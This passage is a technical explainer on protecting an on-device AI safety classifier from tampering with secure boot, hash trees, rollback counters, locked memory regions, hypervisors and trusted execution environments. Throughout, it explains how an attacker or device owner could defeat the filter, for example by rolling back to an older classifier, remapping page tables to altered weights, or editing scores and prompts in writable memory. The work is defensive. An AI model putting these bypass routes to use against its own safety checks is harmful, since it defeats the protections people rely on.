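| Classifier, then kernel | 0058 gives 58; 5823 gives 03 | 03 |
| Kernel, then an altered classifier with measurement 59 | 0023 gives 23; 2359 gives 31 | 31 |

Omitting the classifier, altering it or changing the order gives a different result. With the toy hash, someone could reverse the difference by extending 31 with a measurement of 34, which brings the register back to 30. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256, so software that runs after the altered classifier can't hide the alteration. Each stage must measure the next before starting it, because altered code that measured itself could record the hash of the genuine version.

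Measured boot doesn't block anything by itself. A phone with its filter removed starts normally and accurately records that the filter is missing. The record becomes useful when something, such as a server that requests a signed report, compares it with the expected value. Verified boot is therefore the more direct protection for a filter that has to work offline. Measured boot suits a device whose owner is free to change the software but has to be honest with others about the changes.

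### Checking a large weights file

A device can hash a small file in full before using it. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* recommends this for small partitions such as the kernel partition. For larger partitions, Android uses a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree) through dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature.

To build the tree, the maker cuts the data into blocks, usually 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) each, and hashes each one. The maker then packs the hashes into new 4 KiB blocks and hashes those, and repeats this until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash. It depends on every byte of the data, so the maker needs to sign only the 32-byte root hash.

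A 1 GiB classifier would be the same size as the example device in the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page. Each block can hold 128 SHA-256 hashes.

| Level | Blocks of 4 KiB | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 262,144 | The classifier's file |
| 1 | 2,048 | One hash for each data block |
| 2 | 16 | One hash for each level 1 block |
| 3 | 1 | One hash for each level 2 block, padded with zeros |

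The three levels of hashes take up 2,065 blocks, or about 8.1 MiB, which adds 0.8% to the storage. At the same ratio, the 440 MB classifier that Fedorov and colleagues built would need about 3.5 MB of hashes.

When the inference engine reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes the block and compares it with the hash stored at level 1. It then checks the level 1 block containing that hash against level 2, and so on up to the root. This takes at most four hashes, and fewer if the kernel has already checked the upper blocks. If someone has changed even one weight, the block's hash no longer matches the stored one. An attacker who updates the level 1 hash to match must also update levels 2 and 3, which produces a root hash that the maker never signed.

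Android's developers chose block-by-block checks because hashing a whole partition at the start would delay the phone and drain its battery. These checks save work when parts of a file are never read. Debian's *fsverity.rst*, a copy of the Linux kernel's guide to a related feature, gives the example of an app package full of translations that a particular phone never opens. A classifier gains less than most files do, because a typical neural classifier uses nearly all of its weights for every result, and the kernel has to check almost the whole file before the first one. The hash tree spreads that work over the loading of the file but doesn't remove much of it.

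The tree also lets the kernel recheck weights that it discards when a phone runs short of memory and later reads from storage again. It does this by default, but a setting called check_at_most_once turns off the repeat checks on data to save computation. If a maker used that setting to speed up a classifier, dm-verity would detect only changes made to the storage while the system wasn't running.

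Android's developers recommend that a phone restart when it first finds a bad block. After that, the phone shows a warning and returns a read error to any program that requests the block. The program can then stop or continue without the data. A filter fails closed only if the code that calls it withholds the answer when the weights can't be read.

### Filters that arrive after the system image

A filter needs new weights more often than a phone needs a new operating system, so its developer may want to update the filter separately. Android's vbmeta table allows this by delegation. The table can name a partition and the public key that verifies its signature, and whoever holds the matching private key can then update that partition without changing the table. A phone maker could give a safety team a key for only the classifier's partition. Someone who stole that key could weaken the filter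 but couldn't sign a new kernel.

Notebookcheck reports that Apple stores some frequently updated content in cryptexes, which are sealed disk images that it can replace without a full system update. SecurityWeek's *Apple Debuts Background Security Improvements With Fresh WebKit Patches* describes fixes for Safari's browser engine, but a disk image can also hold a classifier.

A developer can also deliver the classifier as a single file on ordinary writable storage. The Linux feature fs-verity builds a hash tree for the file, makes the file read-only and checks every later read against the tree. By itself this detects only accidental damage, because anyone who can write to the storage can build a tree for their own file. To detect deliberate changes, a trusted program has to get the file's digest from the kernel and verify a signature on it every time it opens the file, because fs-verity doesn't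 stop anyone from deleting the file and putting another in its place. That program needs protection too, so it naturally belongs on the verified system partition.

Android's compatibility rules are weaker for privileged apps than for the operating system. The Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity* requires rollback protection for Android's own partitions. For privileged apps, it only "strongly recommends" a chain of trust that leads back to those partitions. A device maker could therefore follow the rules and still ship its filter in a privileged app outside that chain.

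#### Refusing old versions

Android rejects old releases, whose signatures are still valid, by comparing version numbers. Each signed table carries a number called a rollback index. The phone stores the last accepted value for each separately versioned part n, and accepts a release only if

rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n] for every n

If the stored value for the classifier is 7, the phone rejects a genuine release numbered 6 and accepts one numbered 8. Without this rule, an attacker with temporary control of the kernel could install an old version of Android with a known flaw, restart the phone and use the flaw to gain permanent control. To get past a filter, an attacker would only need to install an old version of the classifier that is easier to fool.

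The stored value needs protection from the operating system. U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, can keep it in a part of the flash storage managed by a small, separate operating system inside TrustZone. However, Android's design resets the stored values to zero when an owner unlocks the bootloader and again when the owner relocks it. An owner willing to lose their data can therefore install an old, genuine release with its old filter and relock the phone.

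Counters also let a computer that has missed several updates install some outdated software. Apple groups its releases into security epochs and raises the number after important fixes. In Apple's example, a computer with 1 recorded as the current epoch will accept software from epoch 2, even if the latest is epoch 5. In Full Security, Apple avoids this by having a server sign every installation for one particular chip, and the server can refuse anything except the latest epoch. Apple's *Secure software updates* says the request to the server also includes a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old approval. Getting this signature requires a network connection at every installation.

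An old signed settings file with a laxer threshold is as useful to an attacker as an old classifier. Apple handles a similar problem on the Mac, where someone might restore an old policy file with a lower security level. The Mac keeps a separate anti-replay value in the Secure Enclave's storage and rejects a policy file that doesn't match it.

#### Bad updates and lost keys

Rollback protection makes it harder to recover from a bad update. Many Android phones hold two copies of the system, install an update to the idle copy and fall back to the other if the new one doesn't start. The bootloader must raise the stored index only after the new copy has started successfully. Otherwise the phone could reject the new copy because it is broken and the old copy because it is too old.

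A classifier can load correctly but still be a bad update, such as one that blocks many harmless prompts in one language. By the time users complain, the phone may already have stored the new index, so it would reject the previous version. The developer can then sign the old weights again with a higher index, or can avoid the problem by raising the index only for releases that fix a security flaw. The device can also revert by itself. According to Notebookcheck, Apple's separately delivered security fixes can be removed if they cause serious problems, which returns the device to its baseline version. If a filter were delivered this way and the owner could trigger the removal, the owner would have an approved way to return to the older filter.

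A signing key needs replacing if the developer loses it and can no longer release updates, or if a thief copies it and can release their own. In both cases, a more senior key can authorise the replacement. On Android, the phone's maker can publish a new vbmeta table that names a new key for the classifier's partition and omits the old one. An optional extension to Android's verification code uses certificates to replace keys higher up the chain. Phones that don't install the new table will still accept the old key.

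No key ranks above the one in the boot ROM or the fuses. If the maker loses it, nobody can sign a new first bootloader for phones already sold. If someone steals it, those phones will accept the thief's bootloader for as long as they last. Makers therefore have good reason to keep that key offline and sign everyday releases, including new filters, with keys they can replace.

### After the weights are in memory

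Secure boot checks the classifier when the device starts or when the kernel reads a block from storage. The inference engine may then keep the weights in memory for days, and secure boot doesn't check them again. Thistle, which sells security software for small devices, warns that any program with enough privilege can steal a loaded model by copying it from memory. A program with kernel privilege can normally write to that memory too, so it could also alter the classifier. Thistle's product lets only signed programs read the decrypted model, but a privileged attacker can bypass that restriction unless the device also has secure boot, dm-verity and a locked-down kernel.

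The kernel also runs the hash-tree checks, so malware that takes over the kernel after start-up can disable them. Restarting the phone loads the genuine kernel and weights again, which removes malware that existed only in memory. A restart does less to stop a hostile owner, who can repeat the attack each time.

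## How do protected registers and memory stop changes while the device runs?

Chips use protected registers to keep a compromised kernel from altering the loaded classifier between restarts. These are small hardware stores that software cannot change after it locks them, or can change only from a privileged state or by a fixed rule. Most hold the boundaries and access permissions of an area of memory, not any part of the classifier, and a circuit checks each memory access against them.

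### Registers with locks, privileges and one-way rules

The processor and other blocks of a chip reach memory over shared wiring called a bus. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, sells a controller that sits between the bus and the memory. Arm's *CoreLink TrustZone Address Space Controller TZC-380 Technical Reference Manual* (2010) describes how the controller divides memory into 2 to 16 regions, depending on the chip. Each region has registers for its starting address, size and permissions.

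TrustZone labels every access as secure if it comes from the TEE, or non-secure if it comes from the main operating system. Each region has separate read and write permissions for each label. If the main operating system tries to write to a region it may only read, the controller discards the data and the memory keeps its old contents.

Chip designers are supposed to connect these registers so that only secure software can reach them. Boot code can also lock them by selecting the regions and then raising a signal called secure_boot_lock for at least one clock cycle. After that, not even secure software can change those regions until the controller resets.

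Apple's chips have a similar lock, which Apple calls Kernel Integrity Protection. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, the bootloader places the kernel and its drivers in a region of memory, and the memory controller denies all writes to that region once start-up is complete. *KTRR*, an independent analysis by Siguza (2018), found three fields that control it, one each for the region's start, its end and the lock. Writing to the lock field freezes all three.

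On processors that follow RISC-V, an open standard, the registers can be inside each core. RISC-V's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* allows up to 64 memory rules per core. Only software in machine mode, the most privileged state, can edit these rules, so a kernel in a lower state can't. Machine mode is normally exempt from the rules, but setting a rule's lock bit applies that rule to machine mode too and prevents machine mode from editing it until the core resets.

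Software can change other registers in only one direction. It can only extend the TPM's platform configuration registers, and it can only raise a version counter. Neither kind blocks writes to memory.

### How a few bytes protect hundreds of megabytes

Chips have few registers for memory rules because registers take up space on the chip and the hardware has to check every memory access against the rules. On a 64-bit RISC-V core, each rule needs eight bytes for an address and one for its settings, so all 64 rules fit in 576 bytes. The 440 MB classifier that Fedorov and colleagues built is about 760,000 times larger.

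| What a register can hold | Size | What it can prevent | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the classifier | 32 bytes | Loading an altered or substituted classifier | Code that hashes the classifier and compares |
| Minimum version | 4 or 8 bytes | Returning to an older classifier | Code that compares versions |
| Threshold | 4 bytes | Raising the threshold until nothing exceeds it | Code that reads the threshold from the register, not from a file |
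| Enable bit | 1 bit | Switching the filter off in the settings | Code that obeys the bit |
| Bounds and permissions of a region | 12 bytes on Arm's TZC-380 | Writing to anything in the region | No further software once it is locked |

A hash, version number, threshold or enable bit has no effect unless some code reads it, and that code needs protection too. Hardware enforces the bounds of a protected memory region by itself, but it protects whatever the region contains, genuine or not. A device therefore needs the hash to check that it has loaded the right classifier and the bounds to keep that classifier from changing.

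Bounds also save trusted software from having to hash the weights repeatedly to detect changes. Microsoft's *Introducing Kernel Data Protection* (2020) lists this among the benefits of read-only memory, because the components that verify the integrity of a running system no longer need to recheck write-protected data.

### A classifier in a locked region

Suppose a phone uses Arm's controller with 16 regions to protect the 440 MB classifier. Region sizes on this controller are powers of two, so the classifier needs a 512 MiB region. The controller divides each region into eight equal parts and can exclude any of them. Seven parts make 448 MiB, which is enough for the weights, the threshold and the token list. The operating system can use the eighth part.

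1. The boot code copies the classifier's files into memory, starting at an address that is a multiple of 512 MiB.
2. It hashes the copy and compares the result with the hash that the maker signed. If they differ, it stops.
3. It writes the starting address and size into the registers for region 15, and excludes the last eighth.
4. It sets the region's permission code to 1010, which lets both secure and non-secure software read but lets neither write.
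5. It selects region 15 for locking and raises the lock signal.
6. It starts the kernel.

The choice of region 15 matters because the highest-numbered region takes priority where regions overlap. If the classifier were in region 6 and region 7 were unlocked, compromised secure software could set region 7 to cover the weights and make them writable. On RISC-V, the lowest-numbered rule takes priority, so locked rules have to come first.

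Because the boot code hashes the weights before it locks the memory, a peripheral that can write to memory between those steps can change weights that have already passed the check. To prevent this, the boot code can keep peripherals disconnected until step 5, or hash the region again after locking it. It also has to finish any writes still waiting in the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Siguza found that Apple's kernel does this just before it locks its own region.

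Now suppose malware or the owner takes control of the kernel an hour later.

| What the compromised kernel tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the weights in the region | Fails, because the controller discards the data |
| Change the registers for region 15 | Fails, because non-secure software can't reach them |
| Take over the TEE and change the registers from there | Fails until the next reset, because of the lock |
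| Restart the phone | Clears the lock, but the boot code checks the classifier and locks the region again before the kernel starts |
| Read the weights | Succeeds, because the region allows reads |
| Direct the app to an altered copy elsewhere in memory | Succeeds |
| Change the prompt, the score or the verdict | Succeeds |
| Never call the classifier | Succeeds |

The controller sits between the cache and the memory, so a forbidden write could temporarily change the cached copy even though the memory itself stays intact. Apple also configures the processor's address-translation hardware to prevent writable mappings of the protected region, which would stop such a write before it reached the cache.

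Locks in a processor core can also disappear during normal use. On the Apple chips that Siguza studied, each core has registers that limit which memory the kernel can execute, and these lose their contents when the core sleeps. When the core wakes, it first sets and locks them again, using values stored in the read-only region. The memory controller's registers keep their values.

### Peripherals, the NPU and remapped addresses

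Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). *Behind the Scenes of iOS and Mac Security* (Krstic, 2019) gives the example of accessories that plug into a Mac's Thunderbolt port. Rules that only the processor checks don't restrict these devices. RISC-V's memory rules, for example, apply only to the core that holds them, so a chip with other devices on its bus needs a separate check for those devices.

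A controller in front of the memory can check every device whose traffic passes through it. The chip maker Microchip uses two such controllers in one of its designs, one for the processor and one for everything else, so the boot code must configure both. Microchip's *TZC_CPU Region y ID Access Register* shows separate bits for non-secure reads and non-secure writes, and the region holding a classifier would have only the read bit set. Controllers of this type can also distinguish between devices. *RegionIDAccess*, a page of software driver documentation on Docs.rs, describes lists of device identifiers that may read or write each region.

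Peripherals can also have their own page tables, which an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) uses to limit the memory each peripheral can reach. But the kernel normally writes those tables. Wang and colleagues note that to stop a compromised kernel from misusing them, more privileged software has to intercept every change to the tables or check every address the kernel gives to a peripheral. Both approaches slow down the main operating system and enlarge the trusted computing base.

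The NPU is a harder case because it needs DMA to run the classifier. If the kernel controls the NPU's page table, it can make the NPU read altered weights from elsewhere without changing the protected ones. Wang and colleagues keep the page table, commands and buffers for protected jobs in secure memory. Before such a job starts, the TEE removes the main operating system's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU reach secure memory. This order ensures that no ordinary job is still running when the NPU gains that access. They designed this to keep weights secret, but it also prevents the main operating system from choosing which weights the NPU reads for protected jobs.

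The processor has the same weakness. Programs use virtual addresses, which the kernel's page tables translate into physical locations, one page (usually 4 KiB) at a time. A compromised kernel can copy the classifier to ordinary memory, change it there, and edit the page tables so that the app's addresses point to the altered copy. The locked region still contains the genuine weights, but the app no longer uses them.

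According to Siguza, Apple therefore put the kernel's own page tables inside the read-only region. The instruction that would switch to a different set of tables is in memory that the processor can't execute during normal operation. The lock still depended on Apple identifying everything critical, and the only public bypass Siguza knew of in 2018 exploited a structure Apple had left outside the region.

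Apps have page tables too, and those have to change whenever an app opens or needs more memory. On newer chips (A15 and M2 onwards), Apple gives control of all page tables to a Secure Page Table Monitor. The monitor runs with more privilege than the kernel and is designed to protect the page tables even if an attacker can write to kernel memory. The policies Apple describes for the monitor govern which code may run. A classifier's weights are data, so protecting them from remapping would probably need an additional rule.

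### Page protection by a hypervisor

A hypervisor can protect individual pages anywhere in memory, instead of a few large blocks. It adds a second set of page tables that the kernel can't edit. The kernel's tables translate a virtual address into what the kernel treats as a physical address, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into the actual physical address. Both sets carry permissions. If the hypervisor marks a page read-only, the kernel can't write to it, even if its own tables allow it.

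Windows offers this to drivers as Kernel Data Protection. In its static form, a small secure kernel, isolated by the hypervisor, makes one of a driver's data sections read-only at the driver's request. In the dynamic form that Microsoft described in 2020, the secure kernel copies data from the driver into memory that nobody can modify afterwards. The driver can check a tag and a secret-like value, called a cookie, to verify that its pointer hasn't been swapped for one to a different allocation.

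Microsoft uses the feature to protect the policy that decides which drivers Windows may load. Attackers had used genuine but flawed drivers to corrupt that policy and then install unsigned ones. Like that policy, a filter's threshold is a small value that software reads once and that should then stay the same. But Windows Internals' *Goodbye Secure Pool, Hello KDP Pool* reports that very few drivers use the static form so far, and that Microsoft replaced the original dynamic pool with a new design in Windows version 26H2.

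The original feature also only partly prevented remapping. Microsoft acknowledged that the feature protected the physical pages but not the address translation that leads to them, which the secure kernel checked only periodically. *Protecting linear address translations with Hypervisor-enforced Paging Translation (HVPT)* (Asmat, 2025) describes Microsoft's remedy. For a protected range of addresses, the processor uses page tables that the secure kernel manages and the ordinary kernel can only read, so edits to the ordinary tables have no effect. HVPT is on by default in Windows 11 version 24H2, but it needs an Intel processor from the Alder Lake generation or later with vPro, Intel's feature set for business computers.

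The second translation slows down every program on the device, not only the classifier, for as long as the protection is on. With four levels of tables in each set, translating one address takes up to 20 table lookups, according to Microsoft, although the processor caches recent results. Wang and colleagues ran the Geekbench applications on a small computer with a Rockchip processor and found that the second translation lowered scores by 2.0% on average and by 9.8% at most.

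That measurement used 4 KiB pages. Larger pages need fewer lookups, but Wang and colleagues found that after they allocated memory for a language model, most mappings fell back to 4 KiB because free memory was fragmented. A classifier loaded at start-up might avoid this, since memory is mostly empty then. Its 440 MB would take about 107,000 pages of 4 KiB, or 210 pages of 2 MiB. A laptop that runs Windows under a hypervisor already has much of this overhead.

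Wang and colleagues chose the region controller instead. The one they describe protects only eight regions, and each must be one contiguous block of memory. If other programs are using that memory, the operating system must first move their data, which took up to 4.2 seconds for an 8 GB model.

| | Region controller | Hypervisor page tables |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit | 32 KiB on Arm's TZC-380 | 4 KiB |
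| Separate areas | 2 to 16 on the TZC-380, eight on the controller that Wang and colleagues describe | As many as there are pages |
| Who can change the protection | Nobody until reset, if the registers are locked | The hypervisor, at any time |
| DMA | Covered if the device's traffic passes through the controller | Needs separate protection |
| Cost while running | At most one clock cycle per permitted access for checking first, on the TZC-380 | 2.0% on average and 9.8% at most on Geekbench |

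The region controller suits a classifier that loads once, at start-up, and stays the same size. A hypervisor is better if the classifier has to change or move while the phone is running.

### Permanent locks and updates

A lock that lasts until the next reset also prevents the developer from updating the filter while the device runs. If a new kind of jailbreak prompt spreads and the developer releases new weights, every phone has to restart before it can use them, so an owner can keep the old filter by leaving the phone on.

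The lock also ties up memory. The 448 MiB in the example is 5.5% of the memory in a phone with 8 GiB, and a game or camera can't use it even when the assistant is idle. One advantage for a safety filter is that no app can push the weights out of memory, although an attacker could still use up the ordinary memory the classifier needs to run.

Wang and colleagues let the TEE extend the protected region as a model loads and shrink it afterwards, so that the memory is free for other uses. The registers must stay unlocked for this, so anyone who takes over the TEE's operating system can open the region. RISC-V has a setting that lets machine mode edit locked rules, but it is meant only for debugging and start-up. RISC-V's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements for memory access and execution prevention* warns that leaving it on gives "a false sense of security", because a few malicious instructions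 can then remove any restriction.

The same extension also includes a locked rule that lets machine mode and all lower modes read a region but not write to it. A device could instead load each new classifier into fresh memory, check it and add a new locked rule, without unlocking the old rule. Each update would use up another rule and another block of memory until the device restarted, so this could cover an urgent fix or two between restarts but not daily updates.

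A maker could also protect small and large items differently. Boot code would lock the developer's public key, the minimum version and the signature-checking code, which are small and rarely change. The hypervisor would keep the weights read-only and replace them only after the signature-checking code had verified a new release. The developer could then update the filter without a restart, but a flaw in the hypervisor would expose the weights. Microsoft's dynamic protection has a similar trade-off. A driver can request memory that it can later free or modify, but Microsoft says that this reduces security.

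### What has to stay writable

Read-only memory can protect only the parts of the filter that don't change while it runs. The prompt arrives from outside, so some program has to write it into memory. A compromised kernel can give the classifier a harmless text and the generator the real prompt.

Each layer of the classifier also writes intermediate values to memory for the next layer to read. If the kernel changes those values, the classifier can produce a wrong score even with genuine weights. Siguza found the same limit in Apple's kernel protection, which can't lock memory that has to be writable at run time.

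The same applies to the verdict. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, stored in a locked register, and the classifier scores an answer at 0.97. The code has to store that score before comparing it with the threshold, and if the kernel changes it to 0.03 first, the app shows the answer. Locking the comparison code doesn't prevent this, because the kernel can pause the program, change the values it was working on and let it continue. These values are protected only if the classifier runs where the kernel can't write to its working memory.

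## Can the classifier run in an isolated part of the chip, and what does that cost?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can give the classifier working memory that the kernel can't write to. Researchers have run language models with up to 8 billion parameters in TEEs on small Arm computers with phone-like hardware, and most safety classifiers are much smaller. The main drawbacks are that loading a model into protected memory takes time and letting a TEE use the NPU takes engineering work. Most of this research is about keeping model weights secret, so its speed measurements apply to a filter more directly than its security claims do.

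### Five kinds of isolation

Most phones have Arm's TrustZone, which runs a small second operating system beside the main one, in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Firmware called the monitor, which has more privilege than either system, switches the processor between them. The TEE can read the main system's memory, but the main system can't read the TEE's. A filter in TrustZone therefore depends on the monitor and the TEE's operating system as well as its own code. Phones usually reserve only a small amount of memory for the TEE at start-up, to leave the rest for apps. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 32 MB as typical, which is less than a tenth of what Fedorov and colleagues' classifier needs. Makers also tend to leave the NPU under the main operating system's control.

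Programs inside a TEE are called trusted applications. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone, does not run a trusted application that fails an integrity check, according to *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019). But ordinary apps exchange data with trusted applications through shared memory that the main operating system allocates, which leaves the prompt and the classifier's verdict exposed to a compromised kernel.

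Protected virtual machines use a hypervisor instead. Android's version, pKVM, splits the hypervisor into a small trusted part that controls the page tables and a larger untrusted part, inside the main kernel, that manages memory and other resources. Every page of memory has one owner, and the trusted part stops the main system from reading or writing a page that a protected virtual machine owns. Because the pages come from ordinary memory, the virtual machine can be much larger than a TrustZone partition. However, it needs its own operating system, which adds to the trusted computing base. On current designs, TrustZone's software has to be trusted too, since it can read everything outside its own partition. By default, pKVM leaves all peripherals, including the NPU, with the main system.

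Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds virtual machines called realms, which neither the main system nor TrustZone can access. The hardware checks every memory access against the memory's owner, and only the monitor can access all memory. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* reports that a realm depends on the monitor and on a small manager program that researchers have examined with formal verification. In 2025, assigning an NPU to a realm was still a planned feature. Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that mobile devices still lacked hardware for this kind of confidential virtual machine.

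A separate security processor can have the smallest trusted computing base, but it is built for small jobs such as protecting keys and would be far too small to run a language model with a billion parameters. It could still store a filter's threshold and minimum version.

On Windows, a program can place part of itself in an enclave, where the hypervisor and the secure kernel prevent the ordinary kernel from accessing its memory. But the ordinary kernel still runs the NPU's driver, so a classifier in an enclave would normally have to use the main processor.

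| Isolation | What must be trusted, besides the hardware | Memory | NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | Monitor, TEE operating system, the filter's code | Typically 10 to 32 MB, though research systems use gigabytes | Usually left to the main system |
| Protected virtual machine on Android | Small hypervisor, TrustZone's software, the virtual machine's own system | Ordinary memory, page by page | Not by default |
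| Arm CCA realm | Monitor, realm manager, the realm's own system | Ordinary memory, page by page | Planned as of 2025 |
| Security processor | Its own firmware and software | Small | Only if the maker provides access |
| Windows enclave | Hypervisor, secure kernel, the enclave's code | Ordinary memory, page by page | Not directly |

### The cold-start problem

TZ-LLM runs a whole language model inside TrustZone. Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights takes up about 8 GB, and a phone with 16 GB of memory can't give half of it to the TEE permanently. The TEE therefore has to obtain memory when a request arrives and return it afterwards. Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, first timed the simplest way of doing this and found that the model had to wait 11.6 seconds before it could start on the prompt.

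| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference program, read the model's description and build the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Obtain a contiguous block of memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the weights from flash storage | about 4.2 s (the remainder) |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |

Obtaining memory is slow because the region controller needs one contiguous block. The weights have to be stored encrypted and then decrypted because the main operating system controls the file storage and could copy unencrypted weights. A classifier with public weights could skip decryption, but it would still need the integrity check. TZ-LLM verifies checksums on everything it reads, since a malicious operating system could return a forged file.

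Without the NPU, the model then needed another 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. The NPU made this stage 12.5 times faster.

### Loading the model while it runs

A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM can load weights in advance. While the NPU runs one layer, the processor can decrypt the weights for the next, and the weights for the layer after that can be read from storage. Wang and colleagues call this pipelined restoration.

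Obtaining memory, decrypting weights and some of the model's arithmetic all compete for the main processor. TZ-LLM runs the model's arithmetic first when it is ready, and otherwise runs the loading step that is needed soonest. It also splits the loading steps into small pieces, so urgent arithmetic doesn't have to wait for a long step to finish. Pipelining shortened the time to the first token by up to 31.7%, and splitting the steps shortened it by up to a further 16.2%.

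The main system copies encrypted weights into newly obtained memory. The TEE then extends the protected region over that memory and decrypts the weights there, which avoids a second copy. As with a locked region, a classifier's integrity check would have to come after the TEE has protected the memory.

After answering, TZ-LLM releases memory from the end of the block first, which keeps the rest contiguous and leaves the early layers in place. The next request can start on those layers while the later ones load. TZ-LLM also avoids most of the program's 2.3-second startup time by restoring a saved snapshot of the initialised program for each request.

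### Splitting the NPU driver

A TEE needs a driver to use the NPU. Copying the standard driver into the TEE would add more than 60,000 lines to the trusted computing base, and switching the NPU between two full drivers takes 32 milliseconds. Most of the standard driver's code manages power, clock speed and the job queue. To run one job, a driver only has to place commands and data in memory, write to a few registers and wait for the NPU to signal that it has finished. Wang and colleagues put those steps in a TEE driver of about 1,000 lines and left everything else in the main system.

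1. The TEE prepares a job in protected memory, numbers it and asks the main driver to queue an empty placeholder.
2. When the placeholder reaches the front of the queue, the main driver hands the NPU to the TEE.
3. The TEE driver checks that it has prepared this job, that the job hasn't already run and that its number is next in order.
4. The TEE driver shuts the main system out of the NPU and runs the job.
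5. It returns the NPU, and the main driver discards the placeholder.

Wang and colleagues added the checks in step 3 to stop an attacker from extracting weights, but they matter even more for a filter, because a kernel that could repeat NPU jobs or run them out of order could change a classifier's score without changing any weights. The main system can still leave the placeholder waiting forever, which withholds the verdict without falsifying it.

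The new driver runs without the privileges of the TEE's operating system, so a flaw in it doesn't expose the other trusted applications. The operating system grew by only 112 lines of code, from about 17,000.

### What TZ-LLM's protection costs

The tests ran on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, 16 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. Its NPU performs up to 6 trillion operations per second. Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on multi-turn chats, chat summaries and tasks in Android apps. They filled much of the remaining memory with other work to make the tests harder.

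| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed of writing after that |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TEE version that loads everything first and uses only the main processor | 76.1 to 90.9% shorter | 0.9 to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model that loads from storage for each request | 5.2 to 28.3% longer | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1 to 21.2% longer for summaries and app tasks; overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for chats | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |

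A classifier's verdict is only a few tokens long, so the middle column matters far more than the last. The 5.2 to 28.3% range fairly measures what protection adds if the phone would otherwise load the model for every request, but the bottom row is the right comparison if it would otherwise keep an unprotected model in memory. Chats had the worst results in that row because their prompts were short, which left little computation to overlap with loading.

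Protection also slowed medium-length prompts. Compared with the unprotected model that loads from storage, the delay rose by 22.2 to 55.3% at 128 tokens but by only 10.2 to 15.2% at 512. A chat message and the classifier's instructions could together easily fall between those lengths.

### Protecting single pages instead of blocks

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search for contiguous memory. Its inference program also runs in TrustZone, but it keeps the weights in ordinary memory. A small monitor, running as a hypervisor, hides that memory from the main system page by page. The main system can still assign those pages and request their return, but it can't read or write them. On a similar board, obtaining 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for a contiguous block. Moving the NPU in or out of protected mode took 0.21 milliseconds.

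Starting with no weights in memory, FlexServe reached the first token 1.85 times as fast on average as a TrustZone version much like TZ-LLM. That version has pipelined loading and uses the NPU but needs contiguous memory. FlexServe's advantage disappeared when no other programs were using much memory.

Page protection slowed ordinary programs by 2.46% on average, close to the slowdown Wang and colleagues measured for a hypervisor's second set of page tables. FlexServe turns the protection off when no protected model has run for a while. Firmware with more privilege stores a hash of the monitor before the protection goes off and checks that hash before it comes back on. Restoring the protection takes about 3 milliseconds. But turning off this kind of protection exposes anything left in the protected pages, as Wang and colleagues note, so the system has to clear them first. A classifier that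 checks every message would have to either reload often or keep the protection on.

FlexServe is unusual in this field because it aims to protect integrity as well as secrecy. With each answer, it signs hashes of the request and the response, much as Jin and colleagues' scheme does for a server. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised kernel can alter an ordinary app so that it skips the signature check. If another trusted application makes the request, the input and output stay protected. An outside developer would find this hard to arrange, because in FlexServe's design the device's maker signs the program that runs in the TEE.

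FlexServe's handling of the NPU driver also needs review before anyone uses the design for a filter. FlexServe moves the main system's driver into an isolated space while a protected job runs. The NPU can then reach only protected pages, so a bad driver can't copy the weights out. But a kernel compromised before the job began might already have altered the driver to return wrong numbers, and Wu and colleagues don't describe a check for that.

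### A virtual machine with its own NPU

Moon and colleagues put the inference program in a protected virtual machine and gave that machine direct control of the NPU. The virtual machine runs Linux, so the NPU maker's closed-source software works in it without changes, which isn't possible in TrustZone. The trusted part of the hypervisor grew from 12,000 lines of code to a little over 14,000. They reduced the virtual machine's system to what inference needs, which left a 17.4 MB image.

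Moon and colleagues tested six small image and text models on a Rockchip chip, with 512 MB of memory for the virtual machine. With protection, the delay ranged from 1.36% shorter to 6.07% longer. Without one further optimisation, the largest increase would have been 33.88%. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it sends an interrupt, a signal for the processor to take over. The main system handles interrupts, so each one forces the processor to leave the virtual machine and come back. The researchers reordered the calculations so that unsupported operations run together, which reduced the number of exits for one text model from 38 to 20.

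The same interrupts create a weakness that matters more for a filter than for secret weights. A compromised main system can signal that the NPU has finished when it hasn't, and the virtual machine then continues with incomplete results. Moon and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could extract a model this way. A filter could fail much more easily, because incomplete results might be enough to produce a false "safe". Moon and colleagues suggest that the hypervisor could check whether each interrupt is genuine, which would address both problems.

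The main system can also take back the virtual machine's memory or the NPU at any time. The hypervisor wipes the memory first, so the weights stay secret, but the classifier never finishes. A filter built this way must therefore fail closed, meaning it blocks the content when the classifier doesn't return a result.

### Arm's newer architecture in simulation

*An Early Experience* tested eight models in Arm's simulator because the researchers had no CCA hardware. The realms had between 300 and 3,650 MB of memory. TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, took up 1,169 MB and ran in a 2,000 MB realm. Running the models in a realm took 17 to 22% more instructions than running them in an ordinary virtual machine. Passing results out of the realm took up to 133% more instructions, but this step accounted for a tiny share of the total.

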